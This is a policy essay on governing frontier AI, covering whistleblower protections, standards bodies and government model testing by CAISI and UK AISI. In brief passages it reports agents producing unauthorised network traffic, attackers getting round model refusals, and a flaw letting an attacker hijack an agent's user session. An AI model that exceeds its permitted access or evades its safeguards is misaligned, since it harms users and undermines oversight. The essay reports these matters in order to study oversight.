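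That figure cannot isolate the effect of unions. European waters include those of Britain, a liberal market economy. Britain gave offshore workers elected safety representatives in 1989, a year after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people, and later rewrote the rest of its offshore rules. The Gulf also had thousands of small platforms, while Norway had far fewer and mostly larger ones. Norway's system did not prevent close calls either. A month after the Deepwater Horizon explosion, Statoil lost control of a well at its Gullfaks C platform, and the Norwegian regulator concluded that only chance had prevented a major accident.

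Company policy on the Deepwater Horizon allowed any crew member to stop the job. In a survey a few weeks before the blowout, however, 46% of the crew said that some of their colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations, so the policy was weaker in practice than it was on paper. The crew also accepted a mistaken explanation for a warning reading in the last pressure test, and people who believe a well is safe have no reason to use their right to stop work. In 2026, OpenAI's engineers similarly saw unauthorised traffic from their agents well before they understood it.

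### When outsiders bear the harm

Miners and rig workers have a strong reason to report hazards, since those hazards may kill them. The harm from a frontier model would fall mostly on people outside the company, so Volkswagen is a more relevant case than any coal mine. Few companies give workers more influence. Employee representatives hold half of the 20 seats on Volkswagen's supervisory board, and the union IG Metall is powerful there. Volkswagen still sold cars for years with software that cheated emissions tests. Its employees had secure jobs that depended on selling diesels, and most of the people breathing the exhaust did not work there.

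Many employees of frontier developers hold shares, which gives them an even more direct stake in their company's success. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned and reinstated him, and within days he was back and most of the board had gone. Whatever the merits of the dismissal, organised employees defeated a board that OpenAI had given the power to overrule commercial interests.

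Staff have also restrained companies. About 4,000 Google employees signed a letter in 2018 against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google decided not to renew it. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that around 300 staff at Google DeepMind in London were trying to join a union, partly over military use of their work. Employees care about more than pay, but a regulator cannot assume that they will favour caution.

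### What works councils can decide about AI

German law gives works councils power over AI in the workplace. An employer needs the council's agreement to introduce technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance, which covers a great deal of AI software. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation board decides. Since 2021, a council that has to assess an AI system has also had the right to an outside expert at the employer's expense. But in January 2024 a Hamburg labour court rejected a works council's attempt to block the use of ChatGPT, because employees used it through their own accounts and the employer could not see what they did.

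None of these rights covers the training or release of a frontier model as such. A German works council could delay a developer's internal use of its own new model if the system logged what employees typed. But the council could bargain only over the effect on staff, and it would have no mandate to ask whether the model could help somebody make a pathogen. German companies with more than 100 employees must tell their economic committee about investment plans, which might include a large training run, but the committee cannot stop the run.

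Swedish employers must negotiate with unions before making an important change to their activities, and a decision to start building frontier models could well qualify. The employer still makes the final decision. These laws apply to little frontier AI development, because the leading developers are mainly American and Chinese.

Strong labour policy elsewhere does not fill the gap either. *From Labor Scarcity to AI Society* (Draudt-Véjares and Zhuang, 2026) describes how China, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore have built AI into their workforce plans. Those plans concentrate on labour shortages and retraining. They treat workers as future users of AI and contain little about workers reporting its dangers.

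### Letters and whistleblowers

Only about 6% of private-sector employees in the United States belong to a union, and hardly any of the people who build frontier models do. American labour law generally protects employees who act together over their own working conditions, but it is much less likely to protect a protest about the safety of the company's product. AI researchers have therefore resorted to open letters.

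In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, while many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. A few weeks earlier, journalists had revealed that departing OpenAI staff risked losing shares they had already earned unless they signed agreements not to criticise the company. OpenAI then dropped the practice.

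More than 1,100 people from AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could deliberately slow automated AI development. Having so many signatories makes retaliation against individuals impractical, much as a union does. Legislators can also see from such a letter that concern is widespread among people who know the technology. But regulators learn nothing from it about a particular model, and nobody is required to respond.

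Workers protected by whistleblower laws can provide those facts. California's SB 53 has protected some employees of frontier developers since January 2026. The EU protects whistleblowers through a 2019 directive, which the AI Act extends to breaches of its own rules. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in 2025. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a U.S. House discussion draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, includes a section on whistleblower protection.

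| | Who has protection | What they can report | Whom they can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law | The state attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues able to investigate |
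| EU directive and AI Act | Employees, contractors, shareholders, job applicants and former staff | Breaches of the AI Act and of many other EU laws | The company, public authorities including the EU AI Office, and in some cases the public |
| Grassley bill, 2025 | Current and former employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law on AI, failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, and security lapses | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress and managers |
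| House draft, June 2026 | Current and former employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law on AI, and possibly some dangers | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress and managers |

California's law protects covered employees who report a danger even if it breaks no rule, which addresses the main complaint in the 2024 letter. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and pass reports to their directors and officers at least quarterly. But the law covers only employees responsible for assessing risk, which might exclude a network engineer who noticed an agent's strange traffic, and it does not protect contractors. California's general whistleblower law covers any employee, but only when they report suspected breaches of the law.

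The House draft has the opposite strengths. It covers nearly everyone who works on AI, and whistleblowers who won their cases would get their jobs back with double back pay. Employees could sue in federal court if the Labor Department had not decided their case within 180 days, and no contract could force them into arbitration. But the draft defines an "AI violation" as a breach of federal law, and federal law still forbids very little that a frontier developer might do. The draft also cross-references the statute that protects federal civil servants who report dangers to public health or safety. This could widen the definition, but courts would have to decide.

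The U.S. House draft would also stop states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. It is unclear whether this would block California's whistleblower rules, since they regulate how developers treat their staff rather than how they develop models. If it did, many people would gain protection, but safety staff would lose their clearest right to report a lawful but dangerous project.

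Of the four, the EU protects the widest range of people and is the only one to protect disclosures to the public. A whistleblower can go to the press if the authorities fail to act in time or if there is an imminent danger to the public. In November 2025, the EU AI Office opened an anonymous reporting channel that anyone can use. But protection against dismissal works through member states' national laws, which a researcher in San Francisco would find hard to use against an American employer.

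### A safety delegate for AI?

Works councils and collective bargaining mainly deal with harms at work, such as surveillance, unfair dismissal and injury. For frontier AI risk, employees are most useful as a source of information. A legislature in any type of economy can protect employees who report risks, as California did without strong unions. Coordinated economies have more experience of getting employers to act on employees' warnings, but they have few frontier AI employees.

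The Nordic right to stop work would add a way to halt dangerous work immediately, which whistleblower laws lack. A report to an attorney general may take months to produce a result, and by then a developer could have trained and released the model. Under a similar rule for AI, employees at each frontier developer would elect a delegate with technical training, who could pause a training run or an internal deployment that seemed immediately dangerous. The delegate would need immunity from liability, as in Norway, because a day's pause could cost the company millions of dollars.

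Elected delegates could still share their colleagues' enthusiasm for the next model, and AI systems may come to do so much of the research that few employees see a hazard. After a pause, someone would also have to decide quickly and competently whether to resume. In Sweden and Norway, a public inspector decides. For a frontier training run, a government would need engineers who could examine the model within hours and a law requiring the developer to wait for their answer.

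## How do national standards bodies shape the rules for AI?

Inspectors need criteria to decide whether work may resume on a Norwegian oil platform. In most industries, inspectors use technical standards, most of them written by engineers from the industry. A technical standard is a document that sets out rules or characteristics for a product or activity, for repeated use. For example, a bolt from one factory fits a nut from another because both makers follow the same standard.

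Standards are voluntary by definition, but governments and courts can give them legal force. Many American states enforce the boiler code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, a private body, as law. When someone is hurt, a court may also treat a manufacturer that ignored the usual standard as careless. The EU is more systematic. Since 1985 many of its product laws have stated only broad requirements and left the technical detail to private European standards bodies, chiefly CEN and CENELEC. A standard that these bodies write at the European Commission's request is called a harmonised standard. Once the Commission approves it and lists it in the EU's Official Journal, any firm that follows it is presumed to meet the law. Firms may prove compliance in other ways, but these usually cost more and the result is less certain.

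The EU chose this method because having governments negotiate the technical details themselves had worked badly. *Product Standards in Transatlantic Trade and Investment* (Büthe and Witte, 2004) reports that in extreme cases they took 10 to 15 years or more to agree.

### One body in Germany, hundreds in the United States

The German Institute for Standardization (DIN) began in 1917, when the army needed factories to produce more. It is a private association, but its 1975 treaty with the federal government obliges it to consider the public interest and follow fair procedures. In return, the government recognises it as the only source of German national standards. When DIN issues a standard, it withdraws any that conflict with it.

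In 2002 the German government paid 13% of DIN's €66 million standards budget. Another 62% came from DIN's commercial subsidiaries and shareholdings, and members paid the rest. About 25,000 experts, mostly engineers from member firms, worked on its committees. According to Büthe and Witte, large corporations dominate the board and the committees, probably because small firms cannot afford to send an engineer to meetings for years.

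The United States has about 700 organisations that write standards, more than 600 of them private. The private ones receive no regular public subsidy, no public body oversees them, and several may offer competing standards for the same product. They treat anyone willing to pay the fees and do the work as having a legitimate interest. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) is a loose umbrella organisation that writes no standards itself. It accredits organisations whose procedures are open and fair, approves their standards as American National Standards, and represents the country abroad. Groups of technology companies often bypass it. Antitrust law partly explains why American firms never built a body like DIN.

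Fragmented standards can be dangerous. When a fire spread through Baltimore in 1904, engines came from as far away as New York, but many of their hoses did not fit the city's hydrants, and more than 1,500 buildings burned. The next year, a private association published a national standard for hose connections. A century later, government researchers found that only 18 of the 48 most populous American cities had hydrants that met it.

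Jay Tate's "National Varieties of Standardization" (2001), a chapter in Hall and Soskice's book, connects national standards systems to types of capitalism. German firms already cooperate closely, so they gain a lot from common standards, and those standards make further cooperation easier. In liberal economies, firms more often compete to get their own technology adopted, and the winner licenses it to the others.

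Britain fits this pattern less well because it is a liberal economy with a single recognised standards body, the British Standards Institution. Mattli and Büthe (2003), in *Setting International Standards*, cite Tate's chapter but argue that the American system differs from the European ones much more than the European ones differ from each other. If they are right, the main difference is between the United States and Europe, and a country's type of capitalism is a poor guide to which kind of system it has.

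### Who gets their way in international committees

The main international standards bodies are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Each country has one member body, and the committees work by consensus. Mattli and Büthe argue that firms do better in these organizations if their national standards system has a similar structure.

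Germany's advantage starts with getting proposals to the people who know the subject. When someone proposes an international standard, DIN passes the proposal to the relevant German committee, which agrees on a position and sends a delegate to argue for it. ANSI receives the same proposal, but the American experts may belong to several competing organisations, some with little connection to ANSI. By the time they agree, other countries may have settled the scope of the standard, which Büthe and Witte regard as probably the most decisive step. Latecomers have to reopen a consensus, and firms whose products differ from the final standard pay to change them.

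Mattli and Büthe based this on 66 interviews with standards experts, most of them between 1999 and 2001, and on statistical analysis of an international online survey of firms, which depends on the firms' own accounts of their influence. Many Americans instead thought the explanation was that Europe has many votes and the United States has one, but Büthe and Witte concluded that this had played no significant role.

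Büthe and Mattli found in *The New Global Rulers* (2011) that American firms had the advantage in accounting standards. The United States had a single strong accounting body, while European arrangements were more fragmented. The advantage therefore seems to come from having one clear hierarchy, whatever the type of economy.

AI may be another exception for the Americans. ANSI has run the secretariat of SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, since the committee began in 2017. Because American companies lead the technology, other delegations can hardly ignore American experts.

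### The EU's late standards

The EU's AI Act imposes detailed duties on "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, policing and critical infrastructure. In May 2023, before the Act was final, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards to support these duties, and their joint committee, JTC 21, took on the work. The standards were due by August 2025, but in April Euronews (2025) reported that they would not be ready until 2026.

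The committee had very little existing work to build on. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre found that members struggled to agree on which new standards the Act required and what each should cover. Adam Leon Smith, a standards specialist, pointed out that JTC 21 was one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory and that no existing international work covered some of the Act's requirements. SC 42 had published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation, in 2023. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission explained that it had judged this standard unsuitable for the Act's quality management rules, partly because the two had fundamentally different concepts of risk.

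In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all of JTC 21's drafts and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together. That October the standards bodies adopted what CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes as an exceptional package of measures. These measures let small groups finish the most delayed drafts and dropped one of the two usual votes.

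CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) reported that the first standard, on quality management for high-risk systems, appeared in July 2026. The standard gained legal force on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. Like the British quality-management standard of 1979 that became the model for ISO 9000, it covers how a company organises its work. A regulator can use it to check whether a developer has procedures for testing and record-keeping, but needs further standards to judge whether the system is accurate or secure.

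By then the EU had postponed the duties themselves. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, originally due to apply in August 2026, will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into products such as medical devices from August 2028. In the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (European Union, 2026), legislators attributed the postponement partly to the late standards and partly to member states' delay in setting up the authorities and checking procedures that the Act requires.

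The EU did not legally have to wait, because harmonised standards are optional and companies could have tried to meet the Act's requirements directly. But many would have had to guess what "appropriate" accuracy or human oversight meant, and officials would have had to fine them for guessing wrong. A private committee's timetable therefore helped decide when the law would apply. Hall and Soskice warned that a government that relies on organised industry gives that industry a veto. Whether or not any firm stalled on purpose, firms have now seen that a late standard can postpone a law.

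If the standards bodies fail to deliver, the Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" with the same legal effect as their standards. In February 2026 the Commission had no plans to do so, though it was considering guidance to fill the gaps. A credible threat to write the rules itself might have hurried the committee, but the Commission would have needed enough engineers to do the work.

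The delay did not postpone the Act's separate duties for general-purpose models, the category that includes frontier AI. The Commission's 2025 request to the standards bodies covers only high-risk systems. For general-purpose models, independent experts wrote a code of practice in under ten months.

### What other standards bodies have written for AI

| Body | Who takes part | Legal force | Work on frontier models |
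|---|---|---|---|
| JTC 21 (EU) | Experts appointed by national bodies such as DIN; Commission officials observe without a vote | Presumption of conformity once the Official Journal lists a standard | None requested |
| NIST (United States) | Government scientists write; companies, academics and the public comment | Voluntary | Draft guidelines on preventing misuse |
| TC260 (China) | Officials, state institutes, universities and large technology companies | Formally voluntary, but regulators rely on it when they vet public AI services | A general framework that covers loss of control |
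| SC 42 (international) | National delegations with one vote each | None, unless a government or a contract adopts a standard | General management standards that any developer can use |

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department, published a voluntary framework for managing AI risk in January 2023. In July 2024 its AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, drafted guidelines for the most capable models. They advise developers to estimate before training how people could misuse a new model, decide what level of risk would be unacceptable, protect the model from theft, and delay its release until safeguards are adequate. These guidelines address frontier risk much more directly than anything JTC 21 has been asked to write.

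NIST cannot compel anyone to follow its advice, but legislatures can write laws that refer to it. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to explain publicly how their safety plans incorporate national standards, international standards, and industry best practices, so a decision to ignore a relevant standard would at least be public.

In China, National Technical Committee 260 (TC260) writes cybersecurity standards under strong influence from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In February 2024 the committee issued security requirements for generative AI services. A company must check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of its training data by hand, and at least 96% must be acceptable. It must also test its model on at least 500 questions the model should refuse and at least 500 harmless ones. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set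 and, to prevent excessive caution, no more than 5% of the second.

TC260's chatbot tests are easy to audit, which is a strength. But many of the forbidden answers concern politics, and the tests measure what a chatbot will say to the public, so they reveal little about whether the model could break into a computer network. TC260's broader AI Safety Governance Framework, updated in September 2025, discusses loss of control and help with weapons, but it offers principles on these risks and sets no comparable pass marks.

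SC 42's best-known standard is ISO/IEC 42001, which the Commission judged unsuitable. Outside certifiers can check whether an organisation meets it, and Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate. The certificate shows that the company has a system for managing AI risks, but not that any particular Claude model is safe.

### Do coordinated systems write better standards?

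Mattli and Büthe found few systematic differences in how firms rated the technical quality of American and European standards. But the firms were judging the standards as users, so their ratings are weak evidence of how well those standards protect other people.

The American Petroleum Institute wrote standards for offshore drilling and was also the industry's main lobbyist. The presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon disaster concluded that the institute's safety standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator", a level that almost every company could already meet. Federal officials had based their own rules on those standards, so the regulations had the same weakness.

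A recognised national body could produce the same result, since it also works by consensus and large firms also dominate its committees. DIN's treaty at least gives the German government grounds to object. The clearest advantage of a recognised body is that a regulator who wants to cite a standard will find one valid document instead of four competing ones.

### Are they too slow for AI?

When Büthe and Witte studied DIN, it took an average of three years to develop a standard. JTC 21 took 38 months from the Commission's request to its first publication. By the usual pace of standards committees, the committee was hardly late, and the original deadline was unrealistic.

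At the rate of progress the UN panel cites, the length of software tasks that AI can complete would grow at least 35-fold in three years. A list of dangerous capabilities that a committee agreed on at the start could be useless by the end.

Market standards can spread much faster than formal ones. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect AI models to outside tools and data, in November 2024, and its competitor OpenAI adopted it four months later. But the protocol had no standard way to check who was authorised to connect until Anthropic added one in March 2025. Companies race to set standards that make their products work together because customers reward them for it, but customers are much less likely to reward a company for a standard that protects third parties from its model.

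China's committee, TC260, also moved quickly, issuing its requirements about six months after the rules on generative AI took effect. Officials were available to settle disagreements. Speed therefore depends largely on how many people must agree, and a government that wants a fast standard has to accept less consultation.

Standards committees can work slowly on rules that could stay useful for years, such as the format of an incident report, the records a developer must keep, and the method for showing that a test measures what it should. Lists of dangerous capabilities and the tests for them go out of date much faster, so they belong in guidance that officials can revise within weeks.

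### Should companies write the rules that bind them?

The legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in 2021 that the real rule-making under the AI Act would probably happen in standardisation. The EU's Court of Justice had ruled in 2016 that harmonised standards form part of EU law, so companies that help to write these standards are helping to write the law.

The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory counted 143 members of JTC 21 and reported in January 2025 that 55% came from companies or consultancies. But in a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group launched that March, civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half. The two counts may differ partly in how they treat consultants, who can call themselves independent while working for technology companies. Outsiders cannot easily resolve the discrepancy because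 the committee's online platform records only which national body appointed each expert, and a code of conduct forbids participants from revealing one another's affiliations without consent.

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho. In November 2026 she found no maladministration by the European Commission but asked it to make the development of EU standards for AI more open (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

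In its defence, the Commission says that turning legal requirements into technical ones takes highly specialised people, and that companies are the main users of the resulting standards. It also gives, on average, about €1.4 million a year to a consumers' group and €370,000 to the European trade union confederation for work on standards of every kind, not just AI. An organisation for small businesses leads the JTC 21 working group that drafts the standards on risk management and quality management. These groups have influence, but they must divide their effort across thousands of standards, while a large company can assign an engineer to the one it cares about.

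Companies' expertise is a good reason to let them draft standards, but a weaker reason to let them decide how much risk is acceptable, because they have no special knowledge of what the public is willing to bear. Officials can also check a draft with far fewer people than they would need to write one. The Commission's review of JTC 21's work, for example, needed about a dozen officials, working from the text and a checklist. Standards for frontier AI would be harder to check, because officials would have to run a proposed test on a dangerous model to find out whether the test detects it.

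## Which governments can test a frontier model themselves?

To test a frontier model, a government needs engineers who can draw out its full capabilities, enough computing power, and access to the model. Two public bodies have regularly had all three for the leading American models before release, though neither can force a developer to cooperate. They are the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST in the US Commerce Department, and the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

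The US AI Safety Institute became CAISI in June 2025, and by October 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). President Trump had ordered agencies in September to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). Most documents about the centre call it CAISI.

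### Getting hold of the model

Testers usually want a developer to provide both the model as the public will get it, to see whether its safeguards hold, and a version without those safeguards, to see what it can do. A model that refuses to plan a cyberattack may still be able to plan one, and an attacker may find a way around the refusal. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from May 2026, reports that developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, and that the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

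Running the tests takes skilled labour. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, a model's performance increasingly depends on the tools and instructions it is given, so testers have to experiment to find its real limits. They also have to read hundreds of pages of the model's reasoning to check whether it solved a problem by brute force or failed because the question was flawed.

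Any government with engineers and hardware can test an open-weight model, as CAISI did with models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, but only after the developer has released it.

| Body | Access before release | What the access rests on |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, United States | Agreements with five American developers | Goodwill |
| UK AISI | Regular access to leading American models | Goodwill |
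| EU AI Office | None guaranteed | Law, since August 2026, but only for models on the EU market |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | No right to it | Goodwill |
| South Korea's AI Safety Institute | No general right to it | Mostly goodwill, though the law makes some developers assess risks |
| Singapore's AI Safety Institute | No right to it | Goodwill |
| China's internet regulator | Officials test public chatbots before launch, largely for forbidden content | Law |

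The EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, had more than 125 staff in 2025, but only one of its units specialised in safety. The Commission therefore invited outside bidders that year to develop and run tests for about €9 million. The Office has the strongest legal right to access a model among the Western bodies, but much less practice in testing one than its British counterpart.

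The Asian institutes are smaller. Japan's had about 30 people in 2025, when the government set a goal of roughly 200 to match the British institute. South Korea opened its institute in November 2024 inside a state electronics research centre, with plans for about 30 staff. Singapore's institute, which grew out of a university centre that had received S$50 million in 2022, has led joint tests with other countries' institutes. China has no single institute but presents a network of universities and state-backed laboratories as its counterpart. One member, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, has published tests for cyberattack, biological misuse and loss of control.

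### What testing costs

| | CAISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | About $15 million in 2026 | About £66 million ($89 million) |
| Staff | Less than a third of the British number | More than 100 technical staff in 2025 |
| Pay for technical staff | Up to $195,200 on the ordinary federal scale in 2025, with more possible in special posts | About £65,000 to £145,000 ($87,000 to $195,000) in 2025 |
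| Computing | A small budget item | Priority access to national supercomputers |

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in mid-2026, puts CAISI's budget at $10 million from Congress plus half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, and the British institute's funding at almost six times as much. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts the ratio at eight to one because it leaves out the loan. The gap will probably widen, because in October 2026 the British government promised its institute an additional £120 million, nearly twice the institute's annual budget, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

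IFP estimated what CAISI would need to do everything that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 asks of it. It assumed a salary of $195,200 for every employee and multiplied this by 1.8 to cover benefits and other costs, which gives about $350,000 a head. It then added 10% for overheads and, on top of that, 10% for contracts and grants and 8% for computing. If P is the cost of staff, the total is

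P × 1.10 × 1.18 ≈ 1.3P

IFP's $84 million total therefore pays for about 185 people and only $5.7 million of computing. That computing budget is enough only if developers run most of the models on their own machines. IFP's cheaper version, at $26 million, pays for about 57 people, who could run basic tests for the worst risks and little else. The administration asked Congress for $27 million for 2027, before Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed how well models could carry out cyberattacks. FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that Jay Obernolte, the Republican congressman who co-wrote the House draft bill on AI, thinks CAISI needs close to $100 million a year.

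IFP also calculated that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's spending on its institute as a share of the government budget. This looks too high. Britain's £66 million is roughly 0.005% of its public spending, which is about £1.3 trillion a year. The same share of the US federal budget, about $7 trillion, is around $355 million. Adding American state and local spending, since the British total includes local government, raises the figure to about $560 million. The $850 million figure implies a British budget of about £540 billion, which is close to what departments spend on day-to-day services, excluding pensions, most benefits and debt interest. The American $7 trillion includes all of those.

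Even the lowest of these figures is more than 20 times CAISI's present budget, but budget share is a poor guide to need. Testing a model costs about the same in a country of 70 million people as in one of 340 million, so a smaller country has to spend a larger share of its budget to do the same work. The comparison also omits American testing outside CAISI, especially at the National Security Agency (NSA), which doesn't publish what it spends. IFP's bottom-up figure of $84 million is more useful and is almost the same as the British budget.

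### Britain: expertise without a statute

When the investor Ian Hogarth took charge of the British government's new AI taskforce in June 2023, the department had one researcher with years of experience in frontier AI. The taskforce had £100 million and the personal backing of the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. It hired from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and universities, and became an institute at the Bletchley summit that November. It later opened an office in San Francisco, close to the developers.

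To attract these people, the institute pays a "technical talent allowance" on top of the normal civil service salary. In 2025 its most senior engineers could earn £145,000, more than half of it from the allowance. But that total was worth about the same as the top of the ordinary American federal scale, so pay does not explain why Britain built the larger team. The institute started earlier, with far more money and a political sponsor who wanted it to succeed.

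Developers have published some of UK AISI's findings. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the institute had sent it more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. In the same exercise, CAISI found two flaws that together let an attacker take over a user's session with OpenAI's agent about half the time, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. By mid-2026 UK AISI was ahead in published findings. Transformer noted that the documents OpenAI published with GPT-5.6, and Anthropic with Mythos and Fable, listed several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. Developers decide what goes into these documents, and CAISI may have reported other findings privately, so the count is an imperfect measure of who did better work.

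In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was among the few bodies able to examine Mythos and Fable before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Developers have good reason to give it access, because they get free testing from people who can draw on the intelligence agencies' knowledge of cyberattacks and weapons, which no company can easily acquire by hiring.

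If a developer refuses, the institute can test the public version, publish its findings and ask ministers to complain. Politico reported in April 2024 that only Google DeepMind had given the institute anything close to the early access that companies had appeared to promise at Bletchley. A year later, Google gave the institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing it. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its commitments, but it faced no penalty.

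The institute also cannot make a developer fix a problem. In a Commons exchange in May 2026, published by Westminster Brief, a minister described British policy as rules that apply where people use AI, plus some voluntary requirements. The Labour MP Anneliese Dodds then pointed out that the institute's testing had not stopped Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, from producing more than three million sexualised images.

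Labour's 2024 election manifesto pledged binding regulation of the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, and the King's Speech that July repeated the aim in softer terms. Ministers then kept postponing the AI bill. In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to "legislate wherever necessary", but the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) commits the government only to explore changes through its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Those changes might cover reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses. That bill is mainly about protecting services such as hospitals and utilities, so it is poorly suited to giving officials a right to examine a model in San Francisco.

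The delay has probably helped UK AISI in one respect, because developers can be franker with testers who cannot fine them. Utilities are similarly frank with INPO, the American nuclear industry's own inspectorate. But INPO can turn to the NRC, the federal nuclear regulator, while UK AISI has no equivalent regulator for frontier models.

### The United States: expertise without independence

CAISI has a small but highly regarded staff. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, previously led alignment work at OpenAI. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. That month, NIST announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in addition to CAISI's existing ones with OpenAI and Anthropic.

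CAISI's political position was much weaker. In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, and Transformer reports that people attributed the decision partly to the administration's hostility to that company. In May the Commerce Department took the details of the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI off its website without explanation. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and in November the head of NIST was still running the centre as acting director.

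Other agencies gained influence over testing in the same period. An executive order of 2 June told the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency to set up a classified process for measuring models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director may decide when to share the results with developers and researchers, according to a letter from the Republican senator Ted Budd (2026). In August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to all AI models, but did not name the companies taking part in the voluntary programme (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director.

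Some of this is defensible. A detailed account of how a model breaks into networks would help attackers, and the NSA knows more about cyberattacks than NIST does. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department for the planned move. Some people told the Associated Press that working closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money.

None of these arguments justifies stopping publication. CAISI could publish its conclusions and keep the dangerous details secret, as it had done before. Budd supported the NSA's role but still asked the White House to let CAISI publish, partly because its reports had warned American companies about security flaws in DeepSeek's models. Publication also protects the testers, because a politician who overrules a secret warning may never have to explain why. Critics quoted by ABC News fear that officials could alter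 or mute CAISI's findings. They gave no example, but outsiders would struggle to find one while the reports are secret.

CAISI's tests also seem to have had little influence on the administration's decisions in 2026 to restrict Mythos and Fable and to delay GPT-5.6. No law requires officials or developers to take the centre's findings into account.

Guardiancich and Guidi's model suggests that liberal market economies should have the most independent agencies. CAISI and UK AISI are both in such economies, but both sit inside government departments and have no statute to protect them. Because neither needed legislation, ministers could set them up quickly and could reorganise them just as quickly. A House bill would write CAISI's role into law and raise its budget to $20 million, the most that House spending rules allow.

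### Hiring from the companies under test

Liberal economies make it fairly easy for a government to hire from industry. Engineers there learn general skills and expect to change employers often, as Hall and Soskice describe, so a researcher can leave OpenAI for the government without ending their career. In Japan, where people in large companies have traditionally stayed for decades, public bodies more often borrow company staff, who later return to their employers.

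But the open labour market that lets researchers leave for government also sets their pay. Leading developers offer some senior researchers millions of dollars a year, far more than CAISI or UK AISI can. The two bodies attract people in other ways, such as the chance to examine every company's models, and should expect to lose them after a few years. Britain and the United States have similar labour markets and pay ceilings, but their experiences differ so much that political support looks more important than the type of economy.

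Shared staff also bring a risk of capture. A tester who hopes to work for Anthropic may hesitate to embarrass it, and one who used to work there may accept its assumptions without noticing. American law bars officials from decisions that affect their own financial interests, so new recruits may have to sell their shares. Ethics rules generally keep them away from matters involving a recent employer for a year. With so few frontier developers, these rules can exclude the people who know a model best. Japan's nuclear regulator had the same difficulty with its no-return rule. Hiring from several rival companies would help, because former employees of one have little reason to protect another.

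Burns's removal points to a different danger. If having worked for a disfavoured company is enough to end an appointment, experienced people from that company will be reluctant to apply. The government will then lose expertise without becoming any more independent of the companies it still favours.

Governments can also become financially dependent on developers. Britain is putting £100 million into a national AI Biosecurity Lab, and OpenAI and Anthropic will together supply up to £200 million in resources, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). The lab is separate from UK AISI, but ministers who rely on two companies for such a large contribution may be slower to challenge them over a test result.

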